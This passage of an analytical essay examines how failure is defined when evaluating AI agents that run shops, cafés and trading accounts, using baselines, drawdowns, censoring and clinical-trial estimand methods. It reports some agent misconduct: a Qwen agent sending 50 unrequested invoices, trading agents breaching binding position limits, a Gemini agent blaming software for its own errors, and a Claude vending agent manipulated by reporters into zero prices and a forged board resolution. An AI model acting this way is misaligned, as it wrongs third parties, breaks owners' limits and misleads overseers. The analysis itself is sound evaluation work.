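Using starting money as the floor ignores how hard that money was to keep. This matters most in trading, where a rising market lifts nearly every account. *StockBench* (2025) compared its agents with buying and holding the same stocks, which returned 0.4% over four months. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (2026) recommends three baselines over the same days: an index fund that tracks the US stock market, an equal holding of every available stock, and a simple rule that follows price trends. Beta is the part of a return that comes from the market's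 movement, and alpha is the part the trader adds. An agent that makes 8% while the index fund makes 10% has kept its starting money, but its owner would have earned more by holding the fund.

A human baseline also has to cover the same period as the agent's run. In Vending-Bench, o3-mini finished with slightly more than the human ($907 against $844). But its runs lasted roughly 107 days, if it stopped selling 80% of the way through, on day 86, while the human's lasted 67. On that estimate, the human's business gained about $5 a day and o3-mini's about $4.

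Other agents make the least stable baseline. Suppose a model fails on Vending-Bench 2 if it earns less than half as much as the leader. GPT-5.5, with an average balance of $7,524, earned 67% as much as Claude Opus 5, so it would pass with Opus 5 as the leader. It earned only 48% as much as GPT-6 Astra, so it would fail once Astra joined the leaderboard, even though its own performance had not changed.

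Rankings also shift during a single test. In *LiveMACE*, Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2026) had five models trade cryptocurrencies and US stocks at live prices with simulated money for about 30 days. They gave the models different kinds of help, such as extra tools or a memory, and ranked them by return throughout the test. Under each kind of help, pairs of models swapped places at least 19 times.

### Falls from the peak

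A drawdown compares an agent with its own best moment. *When Agents Trade* (2025), a study of agents in live markets, uses the standard formula for the largest one:

maximum drawdown = the largest value of (M − V) / M over the run

An account's drawdown is (M − V) / M, where V is its current value and M is the highest value it has reached so far. An account that grows from $10,000 to $15,000 and then falls to $9,000 has a drawdown of 40%, although it is only 10% below where it started. It would need to gain 67% to return to its peak.

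Some trading platforms stop an agent at such a limit. LLMTrader's *Rules & Scoring* sets two limits for competitions between accounts run by language models. A fall of 40% from the peak ends the agent's season for good, while a fall of 10% within one day only pauses trading until midnight. According to LLMTrader's *Trading Constraints*, the pause is meant to keep losses from compounding, and the termination to prevent a loss too deep to recover from. In the terms used here, only the 40% fall is a terminal event. The daily limit is easy to hit, since a single position of the largest permitted size and leverage loses 10% of the account if its price moves 8% the wrong way. Five such days in a row would add up to a fall of 41%, enough to end the season.

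The LiveMACE accounts that had to follow a rulebook faced a stricter limit, which would suspend an account for the rest of the session if it fell 5% from the previous day's close. This limit can't have had much effect, because the worst of the five accounts fell 5.7% from peak to trough over the whole month, and two fell less than 5%.

Over StockBench's four months, by contrast, the passive investor had a drawdown of 15.2%, and the best-performing agents had drawdowns of about 11% to 14%. All of them would have failed under a 10% limit, but none would have failed under a 20% limit. The right limit depends on the market and the length of the run, because a maximum drawdown never shrinks as a run continues. An agent with volatile returns will eventually exceed almost any limit, so a drawdown failure rate means little unless readers also know how long the agents ran.

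Most academic trading agents have no built-in loss limit. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) reviewed trading agents from the research literature and found none that forced a sale at a fixed loss. Researchers can still apply a limit to the logs afterwards. Because the agent wasn't stopped at the limit, they can also see whether the account later recovered.

### The same shops under three floors

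Drawdown is harder to apply to shops than to trading accounts. Shares always have a market price, but unsold inventory doesn't, and E-Commerce Bench leaves it out of total assets, so buying goods looks like losing money. Fan and colleagues traced one Qwen3.5-Plus shop's bankruptcy day by day. Its total assets were 35% below their peak by 3 January, mostly because it had bought inventory. By 22 January they were down 62%.

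A 40% limit would have given that shop's owner more than three months' warning of the bankruptcy in May. The same limit applied to the bank balance would also have stopped every run of GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5, the two highest earners. Their balances fell to about ¥700 and ¥1,300 at the lowest point of an average run.

Fan and colleagues also calculate drawdown unusually, dividing the largest fall by the highest total assets of the whole year, even if that peak came later. If a shop falls from ¥100,000 to ¥40,000 and then grows to ¥600,000, its drawdown is 10% by their formula, compared with 60% by the standard one. Their formula gives a lower drawdown to agents that recover strongly, and it can't be used to trigger an alarm during the year because the final peak is unknown until the year ends.

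Six of the 18 models fail at least one of three floors:

| | Went bankrupt | Average final assets below ¥100,000 | Average fall of more than half the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2 of 5 runs | no (¥702,000) | yes (59%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2 of 5 runs | no (¥258,000) | yes (59%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2 of 5 runs | no (¥130,000) | yes (69%) |
| Kimi K2.6 | never | yes (¥70,000) | no (38%) |
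| Qwen3.6-Plus | never | yes (¥47,000) | yes (58%) |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 4 of 5 runs | yes (¥1,100) | yes (98%) |

Only Qwen3.5-Plus fails all three. Kimi K2.6 ended with less money than it started with, but its average fall from its peak was 38%, below the 50% limit. It would have failed under a limit of one third. Two early collapses pushed GPT-5.5's average fall above 50%, but three very profitable years kept its average assets high.

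Gemini 3.5 Flash is also close to the half-of-peak line. Its average fall is 45% in the published results, but it rose to 50.2% when Fan and colleagues recalculated the falls from their daily records alone. That difference in bookkeeping would raise the number of failing models from five to six.

### How many bad days make a failure?

A healthy shop has bad days, so a floor on daily results needs a grace period. If such a shop falls below its floor on 10% of days, independently from day to day, the formula for missed duties gives λ, the expected number of false alarms in a year. The chance of at least one false alarm is about 1 − e^(−λ).

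A one-day rule would then almost certainly count the healthy shop as failed within a year. A three-day rule would do so in about 28% of years, and a seven-day rule in about 3 of every 100,000 years.

These reassuring odds assume that bad days are independent of one another. In the last column below, 10% of days are still bad, but they cluster, so that half of all bad days are followed by another.

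| Bad days in a row needed | False alarm within a year, independent days | False alarm within a year, clustered days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | almost certain | almost certain |
| 3 | 28% | 99% |
| 5 | 0.3% | 68% |
| 7 | 0.003% | 25% |

A shop's bad days come in clusters. A vending machine that runs out of drinks stays empty until the next delivery, several days later. In E-Commerce Bench, late orders damage a store's reputation, which reduces demand in the days that follow. A storm in the benchmark can also raise food sales while cutting sales of clothes and shoes.

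Seasons and days of the week cause more predictable clustering. In Vending-Bench, a floor that suits a sunny weekend in June may be too high for a wet Monday in February. In the most profitable Claude 3.5 Sonnet run, which was the best in the experiment, the agent noted selling six or seven cans of Red Bull on an average day and eight to ten at weekend peaks. A floor of seven cans a day would have marked many of that run's ordinary weekdays as bad.

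Weekly totals remove the weekday pattern. To account for seasons, evaluators can compare a shop with others on the same date, which is easy in E-Commerce Bench because the calendar of events is the same for every model.

Lengthening the grace period is a less attractive remedy because it also hides real decline. If a shop in serious trouble falls below its floor on 60% of days, again independently from day to day, a seven-day rule has only a 27% chance of catching it within 30 days, because one day without a shortfall resets the count.

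A rule that counts bad days within a window works better here. If failure means at least ten bad days out of 30, the troubled shop fails in 99.9% of 30-day periods and the healthy one in about 1 in 2,200. Clustering would raise the healthy shop's failure rate under this rule too, so evaluators should estimate that rate from runs they know to be healthy.

### Floors on conduct

An agent can stay above a profit floor while behaving in ways no owner should accept. The Qwen 3.8 agent sent strangers 50 invoices for work they had not ordered. It earned nothing from them, but if some recipients had paid, its profit would have risen. A limit on conduct therefore has to be separate from the profit floor, so that good earnings can't make up for a breach.

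An agent can meet a profit floor while failing a conduct floor. *The Control Layer Behind Rule-Following Agents Trading Across Market Conditions* (2026) tested whether trading agents kept to limits declared in advance, including a maximum of five open positions at once. They did so in 23 of 24 cases. In the other, an agent went up to seven positions and stayed above five for 28 days, from 19 February to 18 March. It went on to be the best performer of the group, which would count as success under a profit floor. Under a strict conduct floor, it would still have failed on 19 February.

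Counting every breach as a failure would be too strict, however. Zhao and colleagues gave their agents binding rules, one of which capped any single asset at 15% of the account. The most compliant model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, followed the binding rules in 89% of its decisions, and Qwen3-Max in only 61%. With a decision every four hours, even Gemini would be expected to breach a rule within about a day and a half. A first-breach rule would have failed all five models almost immediately, making it of little use for identifying the safest.

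In many of these breaches, the agents knew the cap but added up their existing holdings, new orders and price changes incorrectly, or they aimed for exactly 15% and left no margin. For rules of this kind, an evaluator can reasonably require a breach to be large or to last before it counts as a failure. But sending a fake invoice wrongs someone the first time, so a grace period makes no sense.

It also matters whether the agent commits the wrong or is its victim. GPT-5.6 Sol spent 18% of its purchasing budget with fraudulent suppliers and still earned the most in E-Commerce Bench. That was careless buying, but the losses already reduce its profits, so a conduct floor should not count them again.

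### Who draws the line?

The rulebook in LiveMACE separates limits set by the trading system, the client's binding limits, and the client's preferences, and prioritizes them in that order when they conflict. This separation shows whose minimum an agent has missed, which a single pass mark does not.

Under one of the client's preferences, two decisions in a row without a trade count as passivity unless the agent can justify waiting. Grok 4.20 fell short of this preference 64 times per 100 decisions, and GPT-5.4 fell short 46 times. A buy-and-hold investor would fall short almost constantly, yet StockBench uses buy-and-hold as its baseline. One evaluator can therefore set the minimum acceptable result by a strategy that another considers unacceptable.

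Different parties have good reasons to want different floors. An owner with other uses for the money will care about the passive baseline, a lender about drawdown, and a customer about conduct. A developer also has an incentive to choose the floor that favors its own model. In the E-Commerce Bench results, Kimi K2.6 looks better under a drawdown floor and GPT-5.5 looks better under a floor set at the starting money, so anyone who chooses the floor after seeing the results can often decide which agents count as having failed.

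Even when a floor is fixed in advance, its exact level is somewhat arbitrary, and the choice matters more when performance declines slowly. Suppose a shop's sales shrink by 1% a day. They fall below 60% of their original level on day 51, below half on day 69 and below a quarter on day 138. Nothing special happens to the business on any of those days, but choosing the lowest floor instead of the highest nearly triples the estimated time to failure. If the shop stopped selling overnight, sales would cross all three floors on the same day, and the choice would not change the estimate.

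## What if people stop, rescue or replace the agent?

An owner who sees sales fall month after month will usually close the shop, put in more money or try a different model well before the balance reaches zero. In most of the real businesses described so far, people decided to stop the business or switch models. For example, the contests ended after 72 or 77 hours, and Anthropic moved its office shop to newer models.

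A stop of this kind is a competing event, meaning one that ends the run before anyone can observe the failure event. If an owner shuts an agent down in June, nobody can know whether it would have gone bankrupt in July.

### Why a stop is not ordinary censoring

Owners tend to stop the agents that are doing worst. A researcher who treats those stopped runs as censored is therefore wrongly assuming that they were as likely to fail later as the runs that continued.

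Imagine 100 shops, each run by an agent for a year. Half are sound and would stay solvent throughout. The other half are weak and would go bankrupt on day 100. On day 60 the owners look at the books and close 45 shops, 40 of them weak and 5 sound but misjudged. The 10 weak shops still open go bankrupt on day 100.

| | Share of shops |
|---|---|
| Go bankrupt, when owners can close shops first | 10% |
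| Would go bankrupt if no owner closed a shop | 50% |
| Go bankrupt or close | 55% |
| Estimated to go bankrupt, if closures count as censoring | 18% |

Of the 55 shops still open on day 100, 10 fail that day, which gives the 18%. This figure is meant to estimate the 50% in the second row, but it is far too low. If the owners had picked the 45 shops at random, about half of the remaining 55 would have been weak, and the same calculation would have given about 50%.

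Counting closures as censoring also makes the estimated bankruptcy hazard too low, at about one per 2,000 days, compared with one per 465 days if nobody had stepped in. The agents look safer when owners are better at spotting trouble, and if owners closed all 50 weak shops, the estimated hazard would be zero.

Researchers might be able to correct this error using the owners' information, but not using the closure dates alone. If the books on day 60 show which shops are weak, a researcher can see that all 10 weak shops that stayed open eventually failed, and infer that the 40 closed ones would have failed too. This works only if owners left some similar shops running, which is unlikely when only a handful of real deployments exist.

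### How drug trials handle interruptions

Medical researchers have the same difficulty with patients who stop taking a drug or switch to another one. The International Council for Harmonisation, which agrees common rules for testing medicines, addresses it in its *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials* (2019), known as E9(R1). The guideline defines an "intercurrent event" as anything that happens after treatment starts and either changes what later measurements mean or prevents them from existing. Researchers must decide before the trial how each such event will affect the quantity they want to estimate.

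When a run in which an agent manages a shop reaches the end of its planned year, it is censored in the ordinary way, like a patient whose outcome is unobserved because the trial has ended. If the owner stops the run in June, that is an intercurrent event, like a cancer patient switching treatments, and it requires a separate decision about how to count it.

The guideline, which the US drug regulator, the FDA, also publishes, describes five strategies. Three of them suit an agent that someone has stopped:

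- Count the stop as failure. In a trial, a patient who gives up a drug because of its toxicity may count as not successfully treated. For agents, this creates a composite event, such as "bankruptcy or closure by the owner, whichever comes first".
- Ask what would have happened without the stop. The researcher estimates how the run would have continued in a stated hypothetical situation.
- Measure only up to the stop. The researcher reports what the agent did while it was in charge and makes no claim about what would have come next.

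Counting stops as failures makes the result depend on the owner's patience as well as the agent's work. A hypothetical estimate relies on assumptions about events nobody observed. Measuring only up to the stop favours agents that owners stop early, since an agent stopped after 20 days has had little time to go bankrupt. The guideline therefore recommends particular care when interruptions are more common under one treatment than another.

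A fourth strategy ignores the interruption and uses whatever researchers measure afterwards. It can work when an owner replaces the agent, because the business carries on, but not when the owner closes the business. (The fifth restricts the analysis to patients who would, or would not, have had the interruption. Identifying the equivalent group of agents would take far more runs than any real deployment provides.)

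### The café in Stockholm

Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm in mid-April 2026 and put Mona, an agent built on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, in charge. In the Associated Press report *The barista is human but an AI agent runs this experimental Swedish cafe*, Brooks (2026) writes that people made the coffee and Mona handled almost everything else. Its instructions were to run the café profitably, be friendly, and work out the details for itself. It arranged the electricity and internet, obtained permits for food handling and outdoor seating, and opened accounts with wholesalers.

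Mona also hired two baristas and made some unusual sales. One customer paid $952 for 300 codes that strangers could exchange for free coffee, and a startup paid $317 to have a pastry named after it for three months. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reports that the café took in more than $4,000 in its first fourteen days.

Mona's purchasing was much worse. It bought 120 eggs for a café without a stove, then suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven, where the staff expected them to explode. To avoid fresh tomatoes spoiling, it ordered 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for the sandwiches. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes an Andon Labs post describing these orders. Brooks reports that Mona also ordered 6,000 napkins and 3,000 rubber gloves. On some days it ordered far too much bread, and on others it missed the bakeries' deadline, so the baristas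 had to take sandwiches off the menu. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs thought the likely cause was that earlier orders had dropped out of the text the model could see at one time.

By 11 May, the café had less than $5,000 left of its original budget of more than $21,000, although much of the spending was on one-time setup costs. Over two months, it spent about $15,000 with suppliers and made about $9,000 in sales. If both sales figures count from the opening, sales fell from roughly $290 a day in the first fortnight to about $110 a day afterwards. Andon Labs then switched the agent's model from Gemini 3.1 Pro to GPT-5.5, but the agent kept the name Mona.

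The replacement didn't make the café profitable. In November, *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reported fewer than 10 purchases on most days. On many days, the fees for running the language model equalled or exceeded the café's revenue.

With bankruptcy as the failure event, the strategies give very different accounts of the same café:

| How the study treats the replacement | Result |
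|---|---|
| As a failure | the Gemini agent failed after about two months |
| By asking what would have happened without it | bankruptcy by about the end of June, if the café got no new money |
| By measuring only up to it | no failure in about 60 days |
| By ignoring it and following the business | no closure in about seven months, but continuing losses |

The replacement should count as a failure only if Andon Labs made it because of the losses. Sources's *What happens when AI runs a store* notes that the company's main business is testing models for AI developers before release, so it might have wanted to try GPT-5.5 even if the café had been profitable. ICH allows researchers to define an intercurrent event by its reason, so that stopping a drug because of toxicity is a different event from stopping it because it doesn't work. A study of agents could likewise count only replacements made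 for poor results, if owners record their reasons at the time.

The date in the second row is a rough estimate. Supplier spending exceeded sales by $6,000 in two months, or about $100 a day. At that rate, the $5,000 left on 11 May would last 50 days. Including wages and rent would make the date earlier, and excluding one-off opening purchases would make it later.

The answer also depends on what "without the replacement" means. Andon Labs could have kept Gemini and refused it more money, or it could have paid Gemini's bills indefinitely so that the café never went bankrupt. ICH warns about a similar ambiguity in "if the patient does not take additional medication", which could mean that the medication is unavailable or that the patient doesn't need it.

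Measuring only until the agent is replaced avoids this guesswork but gives weak evidence of reliability. An agent that goes bankrupt once every 20 days on average, at a constant hazard, still has a 5% chance of lasting 60 days without going bankrupt. The result also depends on how failure is defined. If failure meant falling short of breaking even, the same 60 days would count as a failure.

### One Mona or two?

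Whether the replacement ended anything depends on what the study is comparing. If the agent is the language model, Gemini's run ended on the day of the swap and GPT-5.5 is a new agent. This is the right way to count for someone choosing between models. But very little ended for the baristas, who still worked at the same café and took instructions from something called Mona. For them, the swap was more like a repair to a continuing business. An investor deciding whether to fund AI-run cafés would probably see it the same way.

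Both counts are legitimate, but mixing them causes errors. Gemini ran the café for the first two of the seven months, so GPT-5.5 shouldn't get credit for surviving all seven or blame for Gemini's handling of the tomatoes.

Splitting the history into two runs doesn't fully separate the two models' work, because GPT-5.5 inherited the café's reputation and depleted budget. If the money had run out five days after the swap, the bankruptcy would have fallen in GPT-5.5's run even though Gemini had done nearly all the spending. In a simulator, researchers can deal with this by copying the business at the swap and letting each model continue from its own copy. In a real café, they can only record the cash, stock and debts at the handover.

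For the same reason, the November figures don't show that GPT-5.5 was a worse manager than Gemini. Customers may have visited in spring out of curiosity and then lost interest. The café was still losing money months after the swap, which is some evidence that Gemini was not the only cause of the losses.

An owner may also change an agent's tools and instructions, as Anthropic did in its office shop, so these smaller changes need a rule. Correcting a typo in the instructions shouldn't start a new run, but deleting the agent's memory might, because an agent with no record of its past orders is in much the same position as a replacement.

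### A store that its owner keeps open

Owners can also hide an agent's failure by covering its losses. Andon Labs' San Francisco store, managed by the agent Luna, opened in April 2026 and was losing money in September, according to Schäfer's *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco*. The store's two full-time workers are formally Andon Labs employees with guaranteed pay (Fortune, 2026), so their wages don't depend on Luna's sales.

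In *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, Barmann (2026) saw no clear purpose for the store except marketing for Andon Labs. This is a little harsh, since the company also studies how agents behave in real businesses. Either way, the owner gets something from the store besides profit, which is probably why it stays open. The same is presumably true of the café, because fewer than 10 purchases a day would hardly cover the baristas' wages.

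The survival of these businesses is therefore poor evidence of what their agents can do. An evaluator would learn more from the date the money would have run out without further help. They could calculate it by keeping a second set of accounts that leaves out the owner's later contributions and includes the cost of everything the business uses, including wages and the language model. If the store lost $500 a day by this measure, Luna's original $100,000 would run out on day 200, however long the owner kept the store open.

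These accounts can't show how the agent would have behaved if money had really been short. It might have cut its spending, or made desperate decisions and failed sooner.

### Attacks, crashes and the agent's own mistakes

In late 2025, Anthropic let a Claude agent run a vending machine in the Wall Street Journal newsroom (Stern, 2025, *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine*). The agent started with $1,000 and could spend up to $80 per purchase on its own, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic's AI Lost Hundreds of Dollars Running a Vending Machine*. Reporters talked it into setting every price to zero, and it gave away nearly all its stock. It also bought a PlayStation 5 for marketing and ordered a live fish. A second agent supervised it, but both accepted a forged board resolution from the staff.

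Wilkins reports in *Anthropic's Advanced New AI Tries to Run Vending Machine, Goes Bankrupt* that the people in charge ended the experiment after three weeks. The business may not have been insolvent by then. The Journal's headline put the loss at hundreds of dollars, which would have left some of the $1,000, but The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI kiosk agent bought a PlayStation 5, ordered a live fish* put it at more than $1,000.

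It makes more sense to count the giveaway as the agent's failure than to discount it because few shops have a room full of journalists trying to trick them. Dealing with dishonest customers is part of a shopkeeper's job, and the agent set the prices to zero itself. To account for the unusual conditions, the evaluation can measure how often people attacked the agent. If a thief broke into the payment system without involving the agent, that would not count as the agent's failure.

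The number of attacks can greatly affect how long an agent goes without being fooled. Andon Labs has found that people usually try to fool its agents several times a day at every site. Suppose an agent resists 99% of attempts, independently of one another. With three attempts a day, it has a 53% chance of going three weeks without being fooled. With one attempt a week, the chance is 97%. Real attackers learn from one another, so the odds in a newsroom are probably worse.

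Faults in the surrounding software are harder to separate from the agent's mistakes, partly because agents misdiagnose what went wrong. AI Digest's *I’m Gemini. I sold T-shirts. It was weirder than I expected* describes a Gemini agent competing with other agents to sell T-shirts. It got stuck and published an appeal for help as "a Trapped AI". It had already emailed the helpdesk but ignored the reply. When staff investigated the next day, they found the agent had been clicking on the wrong things. They restarted the system, and the agent went back to work.

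The agent described this as a software failure, but the staff attributed it to the agent. Whether the rescue should count as a failure depends on the role. A human employee can call technical support without failing at the job, so a study could allow agents the same help if the real business would provide it. A study of unattended agents should count the rescue as a failure. The same distinction applies to the San Francisco store, where staff had to remind Luna of a policy it had forgotten.

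A power cut that stops every agent in a building is unrelated to how any of them was performing, so it can count as ordinary censoring. Other interruptions depend on what the agent was doing. Content filters, which block certain kinds of text, can crash a run, and they did so in 45% of one set of logged failures. An agent writing to the FBI about cybercrime may be more likely to trigger a filter than one ordering soft drinks. An agent stuck in a loop may also use up its budget for model calls while a working agent still has money left.

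Researchers can investigate such cases by restarting the agent from a saved copy of the run with the filter fixed or the budget raised. If the agent works normally, the software was probably at fault. If it goes straight back to its loop, it had already begun to fail before the budget ran out.

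## How much does the estimated failure rate change with the definition?

The choice of failure event can change an agent's estimated failure rate severalfold, even when nobody stops or rescues the agent. E-Commerce Bench shows this because Fan and colleagues checked the same 90 runs for many kinds of problems.

### One set of runs, many failure rates

| Failure event | Runs with the event | Share of the 90 runs |
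|---|---|---|
| Bankruptcy | 10 | 11% |
| At least one overdrawn morning | 17 | 19% |
| An order cancelled for late shipping in the first two weeks | 21 | 23% |
| Final assets below the starting money | at least 26 | at least 29% |
| A purchase from a supplier whose scam inflates the price | 32 | 36% |
| A repeat deal for the same item with a fraudulent supplier | 38 | 42% |
| A supplier's opening price accepted without a reduction | 58 | 64% |
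| A product or supplier search repeated word for word | 76 | 84% |

The gap between 11% and 84% overstates the problem, because some of these events hardly matter. Repeated searches wasted about 83 simulated minutes per run, out of 219,000 working minutes in the year. The 21 runs with early cancellations lost 46 orders in total, about two each. Fan and colleagues found that models with fewer kinds of mistake did not end up richer.

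The three events that concern the owner's money are easier to defend as failures, but their rates still differ by a factor of at least 2.6. An owner could reasonably say that agents failed in 11%, 19% or 29% of these runs.

### From shares to rates

A share of runs ignores how long each run lasted. Calculating a rate also requires the exposure, which the published results give only in part. They are enough to set limits on the bankruptcy rate:

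1. Eighty runs never went bankrupt and lasted 365 days each, which makes 29,200 days.
2. The ten bankrupt runs lasted at least 17 days each, the length of the shortest run, and at most 365. They add between 170 and 3,650 days.
3. Total exposure is therefore between 29,370 and 32,850 days, and ten bankruptcies in that time make 3.0 to 3.4 per 10,000 days.

If failure is defined as the first overdraft, the 73 runs that were never overdrawn contribute 26,645 days of exposure. Each of the other 17 runs contributes only the days up to its first overdrawn morning, which could have come at almost any time in the year. Total exposure is therefore between 26,645 and 32,850 days, and the rate is 5.2 to 6.4 first overdrafts per 10,000 days.

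Each rate can only be estimated as a range because the paper gives enough detail to date just three of the ten bankruptcies and three of the 17 first overdrafts. Those dates narrow the ranges slightly, to 3.1–3.4 bankruptcies and 5.3–6.3 first overdrafts.

The rate of first overdrafts is at least 1.7 times the rate of bankruptcies, whatever the missing dates are. There were 1.7 times as many first overdrafts as bankruptcies, and a run can't have more exposure before its first overdraft than before its bankruptcy.

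The missing dates add less uncertainty than chance does. If bankruptcies occur at random, a count of ten is compatible with a true average of about 5 to 18, or a rate of roughly 1.5 to 6 per 10,000 days. The pooled rate also doesn't describe any particular model, since four of the 18 models account for all ten bankruptcies.

Changing the definition affects the estimated failure rate much more for some models than for others. Three of GPT-5.5's runs lasted the full year and two ended in bankruptcy on day 17, which gives two bankruptcies in 1,129 days, or 17.7 per 10,000 days. Both bankrupt runs were first overdrawn on day 8, and no other run was ever overdrawn, so the model's rate of first overdrafts is almost the same, at 18.0 per 10,000 days.

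GPT-5.6 Sol never went bankrupt, so its estimated bankruptcy rate is zero. But it had seven overdrawn mornings, and the spread of its results implies that they fell in three of its five runs. Its estimated rate of first overdrafts is therefore between 16 and 41 per 10,000 days.

### How a constant hazard can look like a rising one

The definition can also affect how the failure rate appears to change over time. Suppose many agents each run a vending machine on Backlund and Petersson's standard terms, with $500 in cash and a $2 daily fee. Each earns just enough to cover the fee until it abandons the job, at a constant hazard of 1% a day. The share that has abandoned the job by day t is 1 − e^(−0.01t), or 86% by day 200.

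None of these agents can be bankrupt by then, because the $500 covers the fee for 250 days after an agent quits, and the grace period adds ten more.

| Study ends on day | Have abandoned the job | Have gone bankrupt | Estimated bankruptcy hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 0% | 0 |
| 200 | 86% | 0% | 0 |
| 260 | 93% | 0% | 0 |
| 365 | 97% | 65% | 0.20% a day |
| 730 | 99.9% | 99% | 0.28% a day |

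The last column shows bankruptcies divided by exposure, as in the calculations above. The same method would give an abandonment hazard of 1% a day in every row.

The agents were as likely to quit on day 5 as on day 255, but none went bankrupt in the first 260 days because their cash lasted that long. A Weibull curve fitted to the bankruptcies would therefore show a rising hazard, and someone who saw only the bankruptcies would think that the agents were safe for 260 days and then suddenly began to fail.

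Changing the daily fee changes when the bankruptcy rate jumps. At $5 a day, the cash and the grace period together last 110 days. By day 200, 59% of the agents would be bankrupt, even though they would quit exactly as often as before.

Profits have the opposite effect. If the agents made $5 a day after the fee until they quit, each would leave behind a larger balance. Only the 26% that quit in the first 30 days could go bankrupt within a year, compared with 65% of the agents that broke even. If failure were defined as bankruptcy, the profitable agents would appear much more reliable, although both groups abandon the job at the same rate.

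### Which event has to come first

In the vending example, abandonment always comes before bankruptcy, so at any date at least as many agents have abandoned the job as have gone bankrupt. The same is true whenever one event is part of the definition of another. In E-Commerce Bench, for example, bankruptcy requires ten overdrawn mornings in a row, so the first overdraft comes at least nine days earlier. Over a whole study, the earlier event has at least as many occurrences and no more exposure, so its estimated rate can't be lower.

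Its hazard can still be lower on particular days. Suppose the break-even agents abandon the job at 1% a day for the first 100 days and never after that, and go bankrupt at 1% a day between days 260 and 360. An evaluator who began watching on day 260 would find many bankruptcies and no new abandonments.

For other pairs of events, the order can vary. The Claude 3.5 Sonnet agent that closed its vending business abandoned the job with $476 in hand and never went bankrupt. The two GPT-5.5 agents went bankrupt on day 17 after 200 and 225 tool calls, or 12 to 13 a day, so they had not stopped working. When the order can vary, neither event's rate is an upper or lower bound on the other's, and readers can't use a study of bankruptcies to estimate even roughly how often agents give up.

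An agent can go bankrupt without losing money overall. In E-Commerce Bench, an agent with ¥500,000 in its platform wallet would still go bankrupt if it left its bank account overdrawn for ten mornings. Bankrupt agents will usually have less money than they started with, though, and the two GPT-5.5 runs ended about ¥10,500 in debt.

A terminal event also prevents any failures that would have come after it. In 11 of the 90 runs, customers' orders were cancelled for late shipping in the last two weeks of the year. A shop that went bankrupt in May could not have this failure, so an early bankruptcy can make an agent's record on December shipping look better.

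### When the ranking changes

In E-Commerce Bench, changing the definition of failure changes which models look reliable. This is more troubling than if it raised or lowered every model's failure rate in proportion. The overdraft counts below follow from the published averages and spreads.

| | Average final assets | Ever overdrawn | Went bankrupt | Finished below ¥100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
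| GPT-5.6 Sol | ¥1,431,000 | 3 of 5 runs | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | ¥702,000 | 2 of 5 runs | 2 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | ¥70,000 | 0 of 5 runs | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | ¥47,000 | 1 of 5 runs | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

Of the four models, GPT-5.6 Sol was overdrawn most often, but it also finished above its starting money most often. Kimi K2.6 was never overdrawn, but it lost money every time.

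With five runs per model, some of these differences may be luck. If GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6 were equally likely to go bankrupt, and two of their ten runs did, both bankruptcies would come from the same model 44% of the time. The difference between GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K2.6 on starting money is much less likely to be luck, since a split that extreme would occur by chance less than 1% of the time.

The way a study averages failed runs can change a model's rank just as much. Fan and colleagues rank efficiency by dividing a model's average profit by its average number of tool calls, which puts GPT-5.5 fourth with ¥192 per call. They note that averaging the five runs' separate ratios would put it seventeenth. It would fall because two runs went bankrupt after very few calls, losing about ¥500 per call, and the second method gives them the same weight as full-year runs.

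Leaving out the bankrupt runs would instead overstate GPT-5.5's performance. Its three surviving runs averaged about ¥1,177,000, which would move it from third place to second on final assets.

### Failure events with several parts

To avoid choosing one definition, a study can combine several failure events into a composite event. Over the same runs, the composite has at least as many occurrences as any of its parts and no more exposure, so its estimated hazard is at least as high as any part's. If the parts are independent and each has a constant hazard, the composite hazard is the sum of the parts' hazards.

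Adding an alternative condition to a failure definition raises the count only by the runs that the other conditions don't already cover. In E-Commerce Bench, "overdrawn or bankrupt" covers the same 17 runs as "overdrawn", because every bankrupt run was overdrawn first. Adding "or repeated a search" would raise the count to at least 76 runs, but the count would then be a poor measure of solvency.

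A frequent part can also hide a large difference in a rare and serious one. Here are two imaginary agents, with independent events and rates per 1,000 days:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| False belief | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| Abandonment | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Bankruptcy | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Whichever comes first | 6.1 | 5.4 |

Agent B goes bankrupt four times as often as agent A, but its composite failure rate is 11% lower. False beliefs account for 82% of agent A's first events, so comparing the composite rates mostly means comparing how often the two agents get their facts wrong.

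A practical reason to accept this drawback is that a composite collects events faster, while rare events studied alone require many runs or long ones. Medical trials use composites for the same reason, and some have also analysed the same patients under two definitions of one component.

### Two definitions of a heart attack

*Initial Invasive or Conservative Strategy for Stable Coronary Disease* (Maron, Hochman and colleagues, 2020) describes a well-documented case, the ISCHEMIA trial. The trial randomly assigned 5,179 patients with narrowed heart arteries to one of two strategies. In the invasive group, doctors gave patients drugs, examined their arteries with a catheter and, where feasible, restored blood flow with stents or bypass surgery. In the conservative group, doctors began with drugs alone and did the catheter examination only if drugs failed.

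The main event was originally a heart attack or death from cardiovascular causes. Recruitment was slow and events were rarer than expected, so the researchers followed a plan made in advance and added hospital admission for unstable angina, heart failure or resuscitated cardiac arrest. This raised the number of patients with an event from 590 to 670. Heart attacks were still the most common event, occurring in 443 of the 670 patients (66%).

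The result therefore depended heavily on what counted as a heart attack. Stents and surgery can themselves injure heart muscle, which releases substances that a blood test can detect. The trial's primary definition counted an injury during a procedure as a heart attack only if these substances reached high levels. A secondary definition set lower thresholds and, in some cases, required no evidence beyond the blood test.

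| Share of patients with the composite event | Invasive | Conservative | Difference in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary definition, 6 months | 5.3% | 3.4% | +1.9 (0.8 to 3.0) |
| Secondary definition, 6 months | 10.2% | 3.7% | +6.5 (5.2 to 7.9) |
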